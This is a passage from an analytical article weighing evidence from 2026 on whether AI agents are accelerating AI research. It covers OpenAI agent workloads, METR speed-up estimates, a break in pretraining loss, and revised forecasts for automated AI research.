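OpenAI's report gives the most detailed account of AI research done with AI. In mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had more computing power.

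Agents did little of the high-level planning, and people still chose which ideas to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Even if an agent did as much useful work in a day as a researcher, total labour would be 4.1 times what the humans supply alone. With λ at 0.6, that would make progress about 2.3 times as fast.

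Other estimates are in the same range. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in July that staff estimates of their own speed-up were about fourfold at Anthropic and twofold in METR's own survey. METR (2026) advises great caution with both, because experiments comparing researchers with and without AI are very hard to run. People can also misjudge the effect. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that early-2025 models slowed experienced programmers down, but finds that newer ones speed them up.

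Code output exaggerates how much AI speeds up work. Anthropic said its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a note listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies an individual speed-up of more than twofold but much less than eightfold.

These figures are good evidence that better AI speeds up research. An explosion also requires the faster research to improve AI enough to produce a still larger speed-up. Without that, a company could double its research speed once and then stay at the new speed.

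### The acceleration of 2026

In November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how well they predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training. Lower loss is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to results for models released since 2022. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

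That is a striking change, but its timing counts against a loop. The break came in February, but OpenAI's agents did less total work than its researchers until June. Most researchers used agents only modestly at the start of the year, and the people who built the first models after the break must have done much of their work before it.

The fast decline in loss could also have a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. An OpenAI executive described the model released around the time of the break as the result of two years of research. If the company solved its problems, used several stored-up ideas at once and then trained on computing power it hadn't been able to use well, loss would fall quickly without any help from AI. The fast decline should then end once the backlog is gone, whereas a strong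 loop would keep it going.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later and teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note of 5 December about the opposite mismatch, in which the sharp break in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in two indexes of capability. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A loop needs better researchers, and better prediction of text is only an indirect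 sign of those.

AI progress had sped up earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's speedup, but nobody credited them for OpenAI's, because agents weren't good enough in 2024. Both speedups may have been one-time gains from the same new training method.

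Another commenter, dprkay (2026), replotted METR's graph of Anthropic's models in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with the Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. We would expect roughly this pattern if Anthropic's staff were using Mythos to improve its successors, but also if Anthropic had found a better training method, and the graph has too few points to distinguish the two explanations. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests watching Anthropic's own index most closely, because it probably contains more of the coding and agent tasks that would drive a feedback loop.

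Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offers evidence on a different part of step 6. He writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This supports the idea that software can improve a great deal without ever-larger training runs. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If he is right about both, better software produced most of the recent progress, but finding better software takes a lot of computing, as the sceptics about experiments would predict.

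Forecasters have revised their predictions faster than evidence for a loop has accumulated. In February, Kwa's simplified version of a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November, the group judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. Its members gave between a 35% and 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

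The group's main new evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company. The forecast shows what would follow from a speed-up like those OpenAI and METR describe if the loop were strong, so it isn't independent confirmation of a loop. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If one arrives by then and the pace of progress barely changes, that would be strong evidence that r is low or that experiments are the bottleneck.
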